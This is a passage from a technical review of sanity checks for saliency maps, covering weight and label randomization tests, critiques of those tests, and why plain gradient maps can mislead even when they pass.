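Gradient maps from networks trained for different purposes show no rank correlation, while guided backpropagation maps agree to a degree that varies a lot with the network. Both methods produce similar maps across these networks when similarity is measured by SSIM, and the gap between the methods is much smaller.

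In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds, and maps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. When the network's top layer was random, they firmly rejected the classifier because the breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. The gradient map's sensitivity to the weights therefore helped them little in practice. They might rely more on maps in a task they know less about, because most people can tell when a dog's breed is badly wrong.

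In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at the methods that multiply by the image. They ran integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the multiplication, randomizing the layers from the top down and repeating each step ten times. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third step on, and SSIM was about half what it was with the multiplication. Other methods that don't alter the gradient during backpropagation were also sensitive to the weights. Kokhlikyan and colleagues therefore attribute the poor results of integrated gradients in 2018 to the multiplication, and recommend comparing maps with and without it.

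They then repeated the test on text, using BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The explanations changed after randomization whether or not they included the multiplication, and the typical similarity between the original and new explanations was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the method gives each number its own value. Adding these values to get one score per word lets positive and negative ones cancel, which removes the pattern the multiplication leaves in images. The experiment did not cover guided backpropagation, since BERT uses GELUs instead of ReLUs.

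### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and names each one. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. They scored the maps for 15 photographs by eye, adding points for changes in texture and intensity and deducting them for faults such as resembling an edge detector's output.

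On Faster R-CNN, an older detector, guided backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients scored 5. Randomizing the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the guided maps, and SSIM stayed high because the patterns resembled each other. On the other two detectors, all four methods had equal scores. EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, did best with every method. It has no ReLUs, so "guided backpropagation" on this detector is just the gradient, and its good result isn't evidence for the guided rule.

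Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. Their data show large differences between detectors, but their judgments are not always consistent. They write in one place that all the methods pass the weight test, and in another that the maps for SSD, the third detector, are insensitive to the weights. Without a fixed limit for how much a map must change, the same maps can be judged sensitive or insensitive.

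The label test compared an SSD trained to find rubbish in sonar images using the true labels and boxes with one trained on random labels and distorted boxes. No method failed the test, not even guided backpropagation, but for some objects the two models' maps differed only in texture and intensity. Adebayo and colleagues saw something similar on MNIST, where the guided backpropagation maps changed but still highlighted the digit.

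### A routine check

Researchers now routinely run the weight test when they introduce a method or a model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the established measures. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) applied it to their transformer, which computes each class score as a sum of contributions from image patches. They randomized the network from the top down and found that the rank correlation of absolute values fell below 0.5 once the final classification layer was random, then levelled off. They took this as a sign that the maps show what the model relies on, but the test can only show that the maps depend on the weights.

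*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a test that randomized only the last three layers of VGG-16. For the plain gradient, the three scores for similarity between the original and new maps were between 0.19 and 0.42. For SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, the HOG and rank correlations were about 0.99 and 1.00, so its maps barely changed when the layers that decide between classes were randomized.

Randomization results can also change how researchers interpret their other measurements. *FedXCrop* (2026), on recognizing plant diseases from leaf photographs, compares Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad on 40 images of apple leaves. Randomizing the classifier's final layer lowered the rank correlation with the original map to 0.39 for Grad-CAM, but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 or less once earlier layers were randomized too. SmoothGrad had been better at pointing to the diseased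 spots, but the researchers advise interpreting that score with caution, since much of SmoothGrad's map seems to come from the image and not from what the classifier learned.

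## Are the randomization tests fair?

Criticism of the weight randomization test began before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), had reported that networks with random weights produce explanations much like those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent integrated gradients, one of the methods criticized, replied in *A Note about* that the similarity came from how the researchers had processed the maps before comparing them.

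### Signs, scaling and shared zeros

Suppose an image has two pixels, and a trained network gives the map (0.6, −0.4). After randomization the map is (−0.6, 0.4). Taking absolute values turns both maps into (0.6, 0.4), so the method appears to ignore the weights. Rescaling can hide a change too, as it did with the maps (1, 1) and (2, 2) in the small network.

The MNIST digits in the workshop paper caused a further problem. Integrated gradients gives a value of exactly zero to any pixel that matches the blank reference image, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black. All these pixels tie for last place in both maps. If two maps share a fraction $p$ of zeros and their other absolute values are unrelated, their rank correlation is on average about

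$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)^2/3}$$

This measure gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Two maps that share only the black background would therefore score as almost identical.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits. When they used absolute values and excluded black pixels, randomizing the output layer lowered the correlation to about 0.4. Unrelated maps should have about this correlation, because integrated gradients multiplies both by the same digit. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by a digit had an average correlation of 0.42. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with black pixels included.

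In the full study, Adebayo and colleagues also compared signed values, including for SSIM and HOG similarity on ImageNet. Their remaining objection to integrated gradients was that a person looking at the picture would still see the bird. Sundararajan and Taly partly accept this, since people look at the pictures, not the numbers, and they call for more work on how to display the maps.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. It seems fairest to test a map in the form people will see, which for many gradient maps means absolute values. The objection also does little to defend guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed similar on the signed measures when the higher layers were random. Sundararajan and Taly tested only integrated gradients, and only on MNIST, and did not claim to show that any method is trustworthy.

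### Photographs with a single object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that testing on images of a single object can make a sound method look insensitive to the network's weights. An MNIST image contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may too. Their saliency maps would then agree because of the image, whatever the method. They suspect a similar effect on ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and in the centre.

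They describe the task as a confounder, meaning a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of one thing on another. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which images the researchers use to test it. To separate the two, Yona and Greenfeld average over several tasks $t$ in which the same image $x$ could occur:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]$$

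Here $S(x; M)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 test is the special case with only the usual task, such as naming the digit.

For a second task, Yona and Greenfeld erased half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the damage. If the two tasks are equally common, an intact digit is twice as likely to come from the naming task, where every image is intact, so the naming task has a weight of 2/3 in the sum and the damage task 1/3. The damage detector's guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network, so the sum is well away from zero even if the naming task contributes nothing.

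That makes the revised test very easy to pass. A visible difference on one task is usually enough, and the researchers choose the tasks. Yona and Greenfeld concede that the condition may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Their images with two objects are more informative, because the right answer is known. In one experiment, they either left an MNIST digit unchanged or added a rectangle or an empty circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition, and each reached 99% accuracy. In their examples, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

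The other experiment used pairs of small photographs from ten ImageNet classes, placed in random positions. One photograph in each pair came from a group that included espresso, bananas and gondolas, and the other from a group that included woks, payphones and baboons. The label always named the photograph from the first group, so a pair showing an espresso and a baboon had the label "espresso". Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it classified about 77% of the test pairs correctly.

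For the fine-tuned network, the gradient and guided backpropagation maps marked only the espresso. For a random network, and for the same ResNet-18 before fine-tuning, the maps marked both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass, and that the test gives no reason to prefer either. They support this with example pictures but don't measure how often the maps are right.

These pictures are hard to reconcile with the broad 2018 claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, because the baboon would not have vanished if it were. But a map can depend on the task a network has learned without depending on the weights that choose between classes. During fine-tuning, the convolutional layers may have stopped passing on the patterns found in baboons and payphones. Guided backpropagation would then leave out the baboon for the same reason it leaves out the background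 of an ordinary photograph, without depending much on the top layers.

The experiment also doesn't show that the map responds to the chosen class, because it compared different networks, each of which had learned to attend to one kind of object. The pointing game does test this, and guided backpropagation usually did worse on it than the gradient. Randomizing only the top layers of the fine-tuned ResNet-18 would help settle the question. If the guided map still marked only the espresso, it would reflect what the network had learned to ignore, but not how the network decides between an espresso and a banana.

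### What survives when the top layers are random

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) came to doubt the weight test because it ranked methods differently from an occlusion test. They used three networks and the first 1000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For each map, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions one after another with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph and recorded the class probability. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP found influential regions much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients did, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three on the weight test.

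The two results can both be right. The patch-replacement test by Gu, Yang and Tresp suggested that a map can find influential pixels without being sensitive to the class. Such a map could stay nearly unchanged when the top layers are randomized. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect standard and that altering the images in a different way would give different results.

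They argue that the disagreement arises because randomizing from the top leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. The network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the random upper ones. If a pixel doesn't affect $\phi(x)$, it can't affect the output either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map should leave that pixel dark both before and after randomization.

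Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 and randomized the remaining layers five times. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps of three photographs kept much of their structure. In a picture of a person holding a fish, for example, the face, hat and outline of the fish stood out both before and after randomization, while the lake and grass stayed dark.

Networks with skip connections preserve even more. When the researchers randomized a single layer of a ResNet-34, the 1000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, because the skip connection carried the earlier signal past the random layer. A faithful map should therefore hardly change. This is a good objection to randomizing one layer at a time, but a weaker one to cascading randomization, which starts with the layer that produces the class scores.

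### Large activations tend to stay important

Binder and colleagues also prove a theorem about a single unit with random weights. Suppose the unit receives $n_L$ large inputs and $n_S$ small ones, and every large input is at least $K$ times every small input. All inputs are positive or zero, and the weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. When the large inputs contribute a positive total, the probability that the small inputs contribute at least as much is no more than

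$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

This works because each total is a Gaussian number with mean zero, and the ratio of two such numbers follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tail has this formula. The table gives some values.

| Small inputs for each large one | Large inputs at least 5 times larger | Large inputs at least 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% |
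| 10 | 18% | 5% |

A region that strongly activated the trained layers will probably still dominate the units above it after randomization, even though the output has become meaningless. Binder and colleagues measured the activations in their three networks and found that the chance of a weaker region dominating instead was small in practice. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations were zero, and a zero activation contributes nothing whatever its weight.

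Binder and colleagues prove a further step, from activations to maps, for gradient × input, one form of LRP, and Shapley values (a method of dividing a total among its causes). In these methods, an input that contributes more to a unit receives a larger share of the map. The plain gradient doesn't have this property. If a unit receives inputs of 10 and 1, each with a weight of 0.5, they contribute 5 and 0.5, but the derivative is 0.5 for both. Guided backpropagation uses the same weights on the way back, so the theorem doesn't directly explain its behaviour, although Binder and colleagues consider its maps consistent with their account.

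The best reply to all this is that randomization destroys the network's accuracy. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) measured the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 and found that it fell to about 0.1%, chance level for 1000 classes, as soon as the first layer in the sequence was randomized. A map may still correctly show where the remaining trained layers are active. But if it looks the same when the network can no longer distinguish a fish from a church, a viewer can't use it to learn why the network had chosen "fish".

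Binder and colleagues suggest randomizing from the bottom up instead, which disrupts the strong activations at the start. Hedström and colleagues tried both orders and found that bottom-up randomization changed every method's maps more, including those of guided backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by the top-down order. The differences between methods shrank, but their ranking changed only slightly.

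### Removing weights instead of randomizing them

Randomizing the weights is also a special kind of damage because, according to the mirror-image argument, filters pointing in all directions can still produce a picture of the input when their contributions are averaged. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) reasoned in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that a change that breaks this averaging should alter the maps, even if it affects only the top layers.

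Zheng and colleagues tested whether modified backpropagation methods are inherently insensitive to a network's top layers by setting weights in VGG-16 to zero. They kept the weights from only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected layers, and only the first row and column of each filter in the convolutional layers. The methods' maps lost much of their content, far more than when Gaussian random weights replaced the trained ones. The researchers conclude that the methods are not inherently insensitive to the top layers.

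This shows that the 2018 result about randomization doesn't extend to every change in the weights. It is less clear that this makes the maps more useful. The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 has 25,088 inputs, so keeping 0.25% leaves about 63, and the backward signal can reach the layers below only through those. The map could lose content simply because most of the paths are gone. Someone debugging a network wants a map that distinguishes useful learned weights from useless ones, and here random weights still produced a good map.

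Zheng and colleagues also tested whether large activations make the map resemble the image. They started the backward pass at a chosen layer of a trained VGG-16, using either the largest 10% of that layer's activations or the smallest 10% of those above zero, and measured how closely the resulting map resembled the image. The choice made a noticeable difference in the lower layers but not in the higher ones, where the map looked much the same without the large activations.

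That is evidence against size as the main cause, at least at the layer where the signal starts. Large activations in lower layers could still play a role, because a signal that starts from weak units in a high layer passes through all the layers below it.

### Noisy maps pass more easily

The similarity scores may favour some methods. Binder and colleagues prove that if two maps don't tend to vary in opposite directions, their expected SSIM is lowest when they are uncorrelated. The same holds for rank correlation. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get an excellent result, because its maps before and after randomization would be uncorrelated.

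Noise can also make a map seem to depend on the network's weights when it does not. Suppose a method draws an edge map, which does not depend on the network, and adds random noise with four times the variance of the edges. Two such maps share one fifth of their variance, so their correlation is about 0.2, low enough to suggest strong dependence on the weights. Without the noise, the correlation would be 1.

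Making the map twice with the same weights can expose this trick. The plain gradient would pass that check, since it gives identical maps for the same network and image. But its grain can still change when the weights do, and the scores don't distinguish a change in grain from a change in what the map marks. Binder and colleagues also measured the mean squared difference between maps, after scaling each map to an average squared value of 1. Unrelated maps with mean zero score 2, and the gradient scored close to 2.

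They divided by the root mean square because dividing by the largest value, as in the 2018 study, lets one extreme pixel affect the whole map. In a map of 50,176 pixels where one pixel is 10 and the rest are 1, dividing by the maximum reduces the rest to 0.1, while dividing by the root mean square leaves them at about 1.

Randomizing the weights may also add noise. Kokhlikyan and colleagues checked how well an explanation predicted the change in an Inception network's output when they altered the image slightly. The prediction error rose sharply after two or three steps of top-down randomization. They suggest that the randomized network's output varies less smoothly with the pixels, which makes its gradients noisier, and note that this depends on how one draws the random weights. Some of the change in a gradient map could then come from this less smooth output rather than from the loss of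 what the network had learned.

### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues designed two new versions of the weight test to address these problems. The first, Smooth MPRT, averages a method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which should remove much of the grain. On 1000 ImageNet photographs, the SSIM between original and randomized maps rose strongly for gradient-based methods but hardly changed for guided backpropagation.

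However, averaging reduced the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had given gradient methods an advantage, but most of the gap remained. Averaging also changes what the test measures, since a person who uses a plain gradient map sees the noise too.

The second version, Efficient MPRT, avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and computes the entropy, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. If $\xi$ is the entropy of the original map and $\hat\xi$ that of the map after full randomization, the score is

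$$\frac{\hat\xi - \xi}{\xi}$$

The idea is that a random network has nothing coherent to explain, so a faithful map should become more disordered when the network is randomized. On this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result.

That reversal deserves some caution, because a histogram discards the positions of the pixels. If a map changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), its bright pixel has moved from one end to the other, but its entropy is the same, so the score is zero. A noisy gradient map may also have little room to become more disordered. The score measures part of the response to randomization, but a method can score badly even if its maps change completely.

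Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and image collection, and no method was best on all of them. Maps made of random numbers ranked lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly worse than the random maps.

They also assessed the tests themselves. A reliable test should give stable results after a slight disturbance to the image or network, and different results after a severe one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average reliability score over 16 settings was 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original. The revised tests scored slightly higher, but many of the differences in individual settings could be due to chance.

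Every method's maps changed to some extent after randomization, so Hedström and colleagues consider all the methods, including guided backpropagation, to pass a yes-or-no test of sensitivity to the weights. In the conference version of their paper, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) likewise recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has any effect, not to rank methods.

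Checking only whether the map changes seems too lenient for someone choosing a method, though. A guided backpropagation map that blurs slightly when the whole network is randomized has changed, but few viewers would notice anything wrong. It would be more useful to ask whether the change is large enough to matter for a particular purpose, and which layers cause it.

### What passing and failing establish

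The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should satisfy. A clear failure rules out some uses but not others. A map that doesn't depend on the top layers can't explain a choice between "cat" and "dog", but it might still help someone find the animal or see which patterns the early layers detect.

Passing the randomization tests establishes much less than failing them. A program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator, then draw the resulting numbers as a saliency map. It would give the same map every time for the same network, and an entirely different one after any change to the weights or retraining on shuffled labels. The program would score very well on both tests, even though its maps would contain no information about which pixels matter.

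The tests are also drastic, since real faults seldom destroy a whole layer or scramble every label. Gupta and Arora therefore call for subtler checks. The later experiment with 10% of the bird and dog labels flipped was one such check.

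## Can the plain gradient be trusted because it passes?

The plain gradient passes the randomization tests on which guided backpropagation does badly, but that doesn't show that its brightest pixels are the ones that led to the network's answer. In some very simple models they aren't, even though every derivative is correct.

### When the score has levelled off

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU:

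$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. Changing $x$ from 0 to 2 therefore raises the output by 1, and $x$ is the only input that could be responsible. But the curve is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero, which researchers call saturation.

Something similar could happen in a photograph that contains more evidence than the network needs. Suppose $a$ and $b$ measure how clearly a dog's two ears show, and the score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. When both ears are fully visible ($a = b = 1$), the score is 1 and the gradient is zero for each ear. An occlusion test that covers one ear at a time doesn't change the score either, because the other ear alone keeps it at 1.

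Guided backpropagation does worse on the one-input network. The backward signal arriving at the ReLU is −1, so the guided map is zero at every $x$, including $x = 0.5$, where the true gradient is 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a repair. It averages the gradient along the straight path from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

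Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In the other example, each ear gets 0.5. The values always add up to the difference between the two outputs, and calculating them takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

It is unclear how much saturation matters in practice. On the OpenImages photographs, integrated gradients located objects less than three points better than the plain gradient, so saturation doesn't seem to be the gradient's main weakness there.

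### Weights that cancel noise

A gradient can also be large for a pixel that contains no information about the answer. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, show this with two pixels. The first contains a signal $y$ plus some noise $n$, and the second contains only the same noise:

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The linear model that recovers the signal is $x_1 - x_2$, and its gradient is (1, −1). In a map of absolute values, the two pixels are equally bright, although only the first contains the signal.

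If the noise is twice as strong in the first pixel, so that $x_1 = y + 2n$, the right model is $x_1 - 2x_2$. Its gradient is (1, −2), so the pixel with no signal is now brighter. Making the signal stronger instead, with $x_1 = 3y + n$, only shrinks both weights by the same factor. The noise therefore largely determines the pattern of the weights and of the gradient map.

Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet have the same problem, because a linear model has no ReLUs and both methods therefore reduce to the plain gradient. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that the same criticism applies to integrated gradients. If the signal is 0.5 and the noise is 3, the two pixels in the original example are 3.5 and 3. With a black reference image, integrated gradients assigns them scores of 3.5 and −3. These scores add up to the correct output of 0.5, but their sizes mostly reflect the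 noise.

Kindermans and colleagues suggest learning from data how each input varies with a unit's output. In the example, the first pixel rises by 1 for each unit of signal and the second doesn't change with the signal, so the pattern is (1, 0). Their method, PatternAttribution, multiplies the weights by this pattern before the backward pass, which turns the weights (1, −1) into (1, 0).

They also tested whether a real network, VGG-16, resembles the example. They estimated the signal for its units using either the direction of the unit's weights or a direction learned from data. The learned direction captured more of the information about the unit's output. If the only noise were independent from pixel to pixel, no choice of weights could cancel it, and the weights would tend to point in the direction of the signal. The result therefore suggests that canceling structured noise is much of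 what the weights in VGG-16 do.

Whether this is a fault in the gradient depends on what the map is for. The model uses the second pixel, since raising that pixel by 1 lowers the output by 1. The map is wrong only if it is read as showing where the signal is. A radiologist could easily misread it that way. For example, a network might subtract the brightness of healthy tissue to correct for an X-ray's exposure, and the map would then mark healthy tissue.

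### Adding the same amount to every score

The class scores themselves are partly arbitrary. As Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, adding the same function $g(x)$ of the image to every score has no effect on the probabilities, because it cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c, \qquad \nabla(S_c + g) = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

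Suppose none of the scores depends on the pixel in the top left corner. If $g$ is 5 times the value of that pixel, adding $g$ to every score gives each score a derivative of 5 there. The corner may then become the brightest point in the map for every class, although the pixel does not affect any probability.

Lerma and Lucas tried this on a VGG-19 in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They summed the activations in the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added it to every class score. Grad-CAM maps made from the scores then highlighted the top left of the image, whether the class was "soccer ball", "maze" or a dog. Maps made from the probabilities stayed the same. Further training wouldn't remove the addition, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. Someone could therefore publish an altered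 copy of a network that gives exactly the same answers but produces misleading maps. Lerma and Lucas used Grad-CAM, but the same algebra applies to gradients at the pixels.

Ordinary networks contain no such addition, and their gradient maps tend to mark objects. This needs an explanation, because the training loss doesn't rule out an arbitrary $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also act as a rough model of what each class looks like. If $e^{S_c}$ is proportional to how probable an image is among images of class $c$, a small step along the gradient of $S_c$ makes the image more typical of that class. A network whose implicit model fits real photographs would then have gradients with recognizable structure.

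To test this, they trained several versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One training penalty (score-matching) brought the implicit model closer to the data, another (anti-score-matching) pushed it away, and a third discouraged large gradients. They then generated images from each network by repeatedly changing random pixels to raise a class score, and recorded how often a separately trained classifier recognized the intended class.

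| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score-matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient maps got better or worse as the generated images did. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average colour and measured the network's accuracy, which should hardly fall if those pixels are unimportant. Score-matching and the penalty on large gradients gave the best maps. Maps from the networks trained with these two methods even identified the pixels unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own gradient maps did. One would expect the opposite if a gradient map mainly showed the pixels its own network relied on. The experiment suggests that much of the visible structure in a gradient map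 reflects what photographs of the class look like.

Srinivas and Fleuret's advice against using class-score gradients to interpret classifiers seems too broad. Yang and colleagues, who knew which pixels were responsible for a label, located them more accurately with class scores than with probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that gradients taken after the softmax have a weakness, because adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient enormously while hardly changing its value.

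### Why gradient maps are grainy

A ripple of this kind also helps to explain the grain in gradient maps. Take the function

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200x)$$

The graph of $x + 0.01\sin(200x)$ stays within 0.01 of a straight line of slope 1, but its derivative, $1 + 2\cos(200x)$, swings between −1 and 3. If many pixels affect a score this way, they may have very different derivatives even though they are equally important over any visible change in brightness.

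A ReLU network's score consists of many linear pieces, and its slope jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that these rapid local changes in the gradient cause the grain in saliency maps. In the extreme form, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists as gradient shattering, the gradients at neighbouring inputs are almost unrelated and look like white noise. The effect grows with the network's depth.

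SmoothGrad averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the photograph:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M$ is the gradient map and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and about 50 copies, so one map takes about 50 backward passes. For the rippling function, the average slope over very many copies is easy to calculate:

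| Noise $\sigma$ | Lowest average slope | Highest average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.005 | −0.21 | 2.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| 0.02 | 0.999 | 1.001 |

With enough noise, the ripple disappears and the slope of the underlying line remains. Noise can also reduce saturation. In the network that levels off at 1, an input of 2 has a gradient of zero. With $\sigma = 1$, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is about 0.16.

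*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. It argues that the method adds higher-derivative terms to the ordinary gradient. With one input, the first of these terms is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2} f'''(x)$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes SmoothGrad's averaged gradient as the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose output is the original network's average output over noisy copies of the input. For functions with enough derivatives, these are two ways of writing the same quantity.

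Both descriptions assume that the program keeps the signs of the derivatives when it averages them. If a pixel's derivative is 1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed values average to 0 and the absolute values average to 1. An average of absolute values is generally not the gradient of any smoothed network.

Researchers still don't know whether the grain in gradient maps is a flaw of the method or an accurate record of what the network does. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls this uncertain but still uses SmoothGrad, averaging over about 50 noisy copies of the image, because the grain hides the rest of the map. A cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate, since SmoothGrad scored poorly at localization on OpenImages.

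However, some averaging can be justified in principle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a result by Yeh and colleagues on which values best predict, on average, how a network's output responds to a family of random changes to the image. These values are a kind of smoothed gradient, and the amount of smoothing depends on the size of the changes. For studying visible changes, an averaged gradient is therefore a better choice than the gradient at a single point.

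### Maps that change while the label stays the same

Rapidly varying gradients also make a map easy to manipulate. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a change people can hardly see. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1000 for each of the three methods. Chance alone would keep about 2% in an image of 50,000 pixels, so the rankings were still related. The maps' overall shape changed much less, which suggests that a blurred gradient map is more stable than its individual pixels.

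Deliberate changes to the image changed the maps far more. Ghorbani and colleagues altered images in up to 300 small steps, trying to move the bright region as far as possible, or towards a chosen place, without changing the label. In a picture of a trailer truck, they moved the bright region to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but the attack worked on it too.

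The change in a gradient after a small alteration $\delta$ is approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of the score's second derivatives. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient can't be manipulated this way. For a curved function of a single weighted sum, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, the gradient changes by a relative amount of

$$(w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

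Suppose the weights on a colour photograph's 150,528 pixel values are all the same size. Shifting every value by a fixed amount, up or down to match the sign of its weight, then makes $w \cdot \delta$ about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as large as shifts of the same size with random signs typically do. High-dimensional inputs are easier to attack because these tiny changes add up. In line with this, the smaller CIFAR-10 images were more robust.

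But this simple function doesn't fully explain why the bright regions move. All its derivatives grow or shrink by the same proportion, so the map looks the same after rescaling. The rescaled map can change only if several units respond differently to the alteration.

### Cleaner gradients from robust networks

The way a network is trained can also make its gradients smoother. Adversarial training repeatedly alters images slightly to make the network misclassify them, and trains it to classify the altered images correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the gradients of such networks follow the edges and other visible features of a photograph, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. These were gradients of the loss, not of a class score.

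Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that the effect also occurs outside adversarial training, with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by adding random noise to its inputs. When they changed an image's pixels to raise a class score, the result looked like that class, whereas with an ordinary network it looked like a grainy version of the original image.

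Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the connection with a linear classifier that assigns one of two classes according to the sign of $w \cdot x$. The smallest alteration that changes the class has length

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\lVert w \rVert} = \lVert x \rVert\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $w$. For the image (3, 4), this distance is 5 if the gradient is also (3, 4), 3 if it is (1, 0), and only 0.9 if it is (2, −1). A linear classifier that is hard to fool must therefore have a gradient that resembles the image.

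The same rule holds for deep networks on average. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of a penalty on large gradients, and attacked 1000 images per network. The gradient maps of the more robust networks resembled the image more closely. The same happened with 16 networks trained on MNIST, except that the resemblance levelled off among the most robust ones.

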